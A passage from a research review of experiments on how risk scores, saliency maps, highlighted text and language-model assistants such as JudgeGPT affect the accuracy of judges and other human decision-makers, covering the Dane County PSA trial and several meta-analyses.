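| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, and seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't mean that a tool has much influence. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA, but it matches the rate for the group that did not.) The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, although the score changed who had to pay it.

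To judge whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to define a correct decision. In their main analysis, cash bail is correct if the person would have committed a new crime after release on a signature bond, and otherwise a signature bond is correct. Nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, a difficulty called the selective labels problem.

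Random assignment gets around it. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond, and each of those people receives either a correct signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. So:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

If 60 of every 100 people get a correct signature bond without the score and 58 do with it, the score has caused two more unnecessary demands for cash per 100 people. The researchers can count correct signature bonds directly, so they can compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

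Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, in unnecessary cash bail, or in signature bonds for people who went on to commit a new crime. Following the score every time would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than having the judge decide without it. They calculate that the unaided judge is the better choice if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

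One weakness is that the same judge decided cases with and without the score. Someone who sees the PSA in half of all hearings may learn roughly how it works and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the two groups more alike. The analysis assumes that no such carry-over happened. The researchers used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, and they cite supporting evidence from an earlier paper.

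Danser, Greiner and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), the trial's final report, reached a similar conclusion in its summary. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, signature bonds fell from 58% without the PSA to 45% with it, and most of the difference went to cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of all cases with the PSA involved new criminal activity, compared with 27% without it. The PSA had no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness either.

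Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. For the other 95%, no choice of bail could have prevented a crime or a missed hearing, even with a perfect prediction and a perfect explanation.

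### Why gains on paper may not appear in court

Simulations suggest much larger benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. The change could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% or incarceration by up to 41.9%.

The algorithm could do this because the judges ranked defendants poorly by risk. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people from every risk level instead of starting with the riskiest. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, since the lenient judges' releases gave some evidence about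 people the strict judges would have jailed.

In such a simulation, the algorithm decides every case. When it only advises, it can improve accuracy only in cases where the judge changes a decision because of the advice:

gain in accuracy = share of decisions changed × (share changed for the better − share changed for the worse)

If the score in Dane County changed 5.6% of decisions, and 60% of those changes were for the better, the share of correct decisions would rise by 0.056 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.1 percentage points. If about 30% of decisions were wrong without the score, a trial would need roughly 26,000 cases in each group to detect that gain reliably. The Dane County analysis had fewer than 1,000 in each, so it could easily have missed it.

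The advice also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, while the PSA adds up points for a few facts. And jailing someone before trial prevents them from missing court, but someone who pays cash bail goes free and may still miss it.

Judges also have goals that the algorithm may leave out. A sentence is partly a punishment for the crime, so a judge may reject a recommendation while accepting the prediction behind it. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, always following the Virginia tool's recommendations to avoid jail would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration, but slightly increased reoffending. Explaining the score wouldn't settle whether those reductions justify the additional reoffending.

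Kleinberg and colleagues also found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. A map that highlighted the charge could therefore backfire in the way Noti and colleagues' model suggests.

### Language-model assistants for judges

Many judges now use AI for research and drafting rather than for risk scores. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that over 60% of US federal judges who responded to a survey had used an AI tool in their work at least once, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Only 112 of the 502 judges selected responded, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), so the true figures could be quite different. Hoodline's *LA Superior Court Pilots Learned Hand AI For Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a small group of Los Angeles judges began using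 an assistant to sort records, summarise filings and draft orders.

In the largest trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training on how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

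For each question, JudgeGPT searches a collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the ten most relevant passages to the language model. The answer cites these passages in footnotes, which the judge can open and check.

Judges given the specific training logged in about 56 more times than the group without access, and those given the general course logged in about 10 more times. The specific training also shifted judges' use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where the answers are harder to verify.

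Court output seems to have risen. In a district with the median share of treated judges, about 20%, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals per resolved case did not increase. The estimate is less certain than the results on how much judges used the tool, because the researchers randomised judges but had court records only for whole districts. It also implies that, unless colleagues benefited too, each treated judge resolved about 30% more cases, which is a large increase for a tool that the average trained judge opened once or twice a week.

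The trial didn't measure whether judges reached the right result more often. Appeals are only a rough guide to this, since people may accept a wrong decision because an appeal is too expensive. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of pairs for the group with specific training, against 42% for the group without access. This comparison measures the quality of the writing and reasoning. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time.

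Both groups with JudgeGPT had the same footnotes, so the trial can't show whether the sources helped. A search for trials of language-model assistants with judges from 2025 and 2026 found none that varied the explanation. The field studies all tested advice, assistance or a wider reform, and only the eight think-aloud sessions tested an explanation:

| Study | What changed for the judges | Did the explanation vary? |
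|---|---|---|
| Yacoby and colleagues, invented cases | Counterfactuals appeared after a first decision | Yes, but with no comparison group |
| Dane County, real hearings | Judges saw the PSA or did not | No |
| MDRC, real courts | The court system introduced the PSA and other reforms | No |
| Virginia, real sentencing | The state introduced a risk tool | No |
| Mehmood and colleagues, real courts | Judges received JudgeGPT, training or both | No |

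## Reviews and experiments outside law: what saliency maps do to human performance

Few legal experiments have varied the explanation, but dozens of experiments with images have. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for image-recognition networks. Of the 47 that compared people's performance with and without the maps, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 a cost, such as lower accuracy or slower work. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit for some images and none for others.

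The count doesn't show how large the benefits were. Müller also accepted small and poorly designed studies, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical tests. Some studies that found no benefit may therefore have missed a small one, and some of the reported benefits may be due to chance. The review is more informative about the conditions that went with each result.

### Where the maps helped

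The task made the most difference:

| What people had to do | Usual result with a saliency map |
|---|---|
| Spot a bias or bug in the AI | Benefit |
| Learn how the AI tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | Benefit |
| Work out why the AI confuses similar images | No benefit |
| Classify everyday objects | No benefit |
| Classify difficult images, including medical scans | Usually no benefit, sometimes a cost |
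| Learn a category from highlighted examples, then classify without help | Benefit |

Müller's explanation is that a map shows which part of a picture the network used but not how the network interpreted it. For instance, maps didn't improve people's guesses about the age of a face. People presumably already knew where to look but had difficulty turning wrinkles into a number of years. Someone weighing a highlighted offer to sell a domain name has a similar difficulty.

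The effect of the maps also depended on whether the AI was right. Maps helped people judge the AI mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the picture only when the prediction was correct. In one medical study, maps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. A lawyer using an advice tool has to judge the case, which is more like judging the picture than judging the AI.

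Better maps did not always improve performance. People guessed ages equally well with normal and distorted maps, and in another study well-placed highlighting led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. But experienced chess players chose better moves with one kind of map and worse moves with two others, which highlighted too many or too few squares. The drawing style can also change how people judge a map. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found that people more readily accept a map as matching an object when it covers too much than when it covers too little.

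Finally, maps showed benefits more often when researchers compared them with something weak, such as random guessing. Ordinary maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with other explanations or with extended versions of the maps, although researchers often design such studies to show off a new method. People with maps usually did no better than the AI alone. In the few studies where they did, people without maps, or with deliberately uninformative ones, improved by similar amounts.

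Several of the studies found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. People tend to assume that the AI is right when the map highlights a sensible part of the picture. In one 2023 experiment, people agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

### Predicting a model and predicting the world

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the clearer benefits. In the study, 64 people guessed whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each guess, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for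 these examples, made with relevance propagation.

People with maps guessed the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). That is about 8.5 photographs out of 14 instead of 7.7, where tossing a coin would get 7 on average. The maps helped participants notice some features the network responded to, but Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that they gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

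In this task, the correct answer was the network's output. If the network missed an obvious horse, a participant who expected it to find the horse was wrong. Someone predicting a court's decision needs to know what the court will do, which a saliency map of the model does not directly show.

A simple calculation shows how much of the benefit might survive. Suppose people use their guess about a model's answer as their own forecast of a two-way outcome. Let q be the share of the model's answers they guess correctly and a the model's accuracy. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, their forecasts are right with probability:

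q·a + (1 − q)(1 − a)

With a model that is right 80% of the time, increasing q by 5.6 points, from 0.551 to 0.607, raises forecast accuracy by only 3.4 points, from about 53% to 56%. An advice tool already shows the model's prediction, so users don't need a map to guess it.

Being able to predict a model's answer still helps someone who knows the cases well enough to see when that answer will be wrong. But as Müller notes, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that results from tasks about the AI don't reliably carry over to tasks about the decision itself.

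### Pooled results for people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which apart from a small-sample correction is:

g = (average performance together − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

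People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would be a loss of 2.3 points.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same kind of display and an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

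To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have been right in at least 63% of the cases the AI got wrong, even if they accepted every correct answer: (0.90 − 0.73)/0.27 = 0.63. On the hotel reviews, they could have reached 69% without correcting any of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to them. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the analysis compares results from experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide a modest benefit of explanations.

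In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

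That finding only weakly supports saliency maps. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They also excluded simple predictive models, and a generative AI's explanation is more likely to be a written argument than a coloured map. Comparing people who have AI help with people alone also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

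The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that adding explanations from explainable AI (XAI) improves performance only slightly more than AI advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger effects. It found no significant difference between types of explanation. The reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where an explanation added nothing measurable to a bare prediction, fits the finding of small gains.

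Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, give a reason why explanations had looked better in earlier studies. Those studies had found improvements only where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the combined team, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Explanations didn't add to that gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

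### Highlighted words and changed minds

In an older experiment by Lai and Tan, participants tried to identify deceptive reviews, a task closer to law than judging photographs because it uses text. The experiment also tested highlighting without a prediction, which is rare. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues' summary, explanations without a prediction helped people slightly, and showing the prediction helped much more. Highlighted words also increased people's trust in the predictions, even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

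In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) studied how readers use highlighting. They asked 30 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees in science or technical fields to judge whether medical articles belonged to the topics a model had predicted. Each person judged 12 titles and abstracts with only the predicted topic shown, and another 12 with highlighted sentences and the model's confidence score also shown. Half of the predictions were wrong, so always agreeing with the model would have scored 50%.

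To score a sentence, the software treated it as if it were a whole article and calculated the probability p that it belonged to the topic:

score = max(0, p − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.6 and gets a fairly strong colour. Sentences with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 both score zero and stay white, so readers see the evidence for the prediction but not the evidence against it. A legal tool built this way would highlight the signs of bad faith in a complaint and leave a sentence about the respondent's legitimate business unmarked.

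Readers were right 63% of the time with the extra features and 60% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the features, they took 120 seconds per article instead of 105 and rated their confidence 5.2 out of 7 instead of 3.7. With 360 judgments in each condition, the margin of error on the accuracy difference is roughly 7 points either way, so a useful benefit remains possible. The experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the confidence figures.

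Interviews showed how the features had misled people. Some accepted a wrong topic because the highlighted sentences contained the right keywords, without checking whether those sentences described the article's main subject. Some rejected a correct topic because the model's confidence was only about 60%. Others skipped sentences that weren't highlighted and missed important information. Qu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on toxic online comments in which readers made the same mistake.

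The highlighting also had benefits that the accuracy scores don't measure. Readers used it to decide which unfamiliar terms to look up, and some caught the model's errors because the brightest sentences made no sense as evidence. In one case, the highlighted keywords came from a sentence about future research. Readers had to understand the article to catch that error, because anyone who only matched keywords would have agreed with the model.

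Highlighting may also be a weak way to change someone's mind. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), 283 people read tables of data about university students and predicted who would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final one. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each fact as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or written text.

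When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, highlighting didn't significantly change the odds of switching to the AI's answer. Bar charts raised those odds about fivefold and written text more than sixfold. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the charts and text were tested in a second round that used a real model. The highlighting was tested in the first round, where the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and derived the highlighting from them.

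Across all the conditions, people switched in 48% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% when the AI was wrong and they were right. Participants with no previous experience of AI who read the written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but did little to help them tell good advice from bad. iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes research on innovation screening that similarly found that written explanations can discourage people from overruling bad advice.

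Spillner and colleagues also found that people often barely looked at the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. They are therefore least likely to pay attention to a map that exposes the AI's bad reasons when they are making the same mistake as the AI.

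The most recent test of word-level highlighting is in a master's thesis, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, asked people whether short news items were true, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw words highlighted by SHAP. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it in both conditions, so highlighting had no clear effect on agreement with bad advice. The number of wrong predictions was modest, however, and smaller effects in either direction remain possible.

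### How much of this applies to legal text

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, which is a serious risk for legal tools. Studies with photographs and the experiments by Bansal and colleagues both found this effect, though the results of Qu and colleagues and of Yao suggest that highlighting doesn't always cause it. Most participants in this research were lay people doing short tasks. Lawyers may know enough to reject a bad prediction, but they may also work under more time pressure and find a highlight that makes legal sense more convincing than lay people would.

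Readers could neglect unhighlighted text more in law than in most of these experiments. Qu and colleagues' readers missed important sentences in a title and abstract, which take only a minute or two to read. A 50-page case file has much more text to miss, and readers have a stronger reason to skip some of it because it takes so long to read.

The length of legal files also makes the null results on images weak evidence about reading time. A person can take in a photograph of a horse almost at once, so a saliency map can hardly shorten the search. Highlighting a complaint can shorten it a lot, and the law students answered factual questions 30% faster with highlighting.

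The accuracy of a legal map may matter even though map quality made little difference in the image studies. Müller suspects it made little difference because most of the tasks didn't depend on knowing where to look. In a simulated factory inspection, people looking for faults did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Searching a long file is more like that inspection than like guessing someone's age, so a map that marks the wrong paragraphs could do real harm.

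Highlighted words are in one way easier to interpret than highlighted pixels. The phrase "offered to sell" has a meaning of its own, whereas a bright patch on a fox doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour or the shape. But a word's connection with the outcome may still be unclear. In work on fake hotel reviews that Qu and colleagues describe, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. Perhaps people who had really stayed there named the neighbourhood instead, but a reader who saw only the highlighted word would have to work that out.

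The benefit for finding flaws in an AI should carry over to people who build and audit legal models, who could check whether a model relies on irrelevant cues such as paragraph numbers. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants removed words that seemed unlikely to help a text model on new material, and the model's accuracy on new material improved. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so the participants might have chosen the same words unaided.

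The benefit for learning is less certain to carry over to court decisions. People who trained on highlighted pictures later classified new ones better without help, but those categories had visible features that stayed the same across pictures. By contrast, the importance of an offer to sell a domain name depends on the rest of the case. Liu and colleagues' participants learned nothing measurable about reoffending from six explained examples, and I have found no experiment that trained people on highlighted judgments and then tested them on new cases without highlighting.
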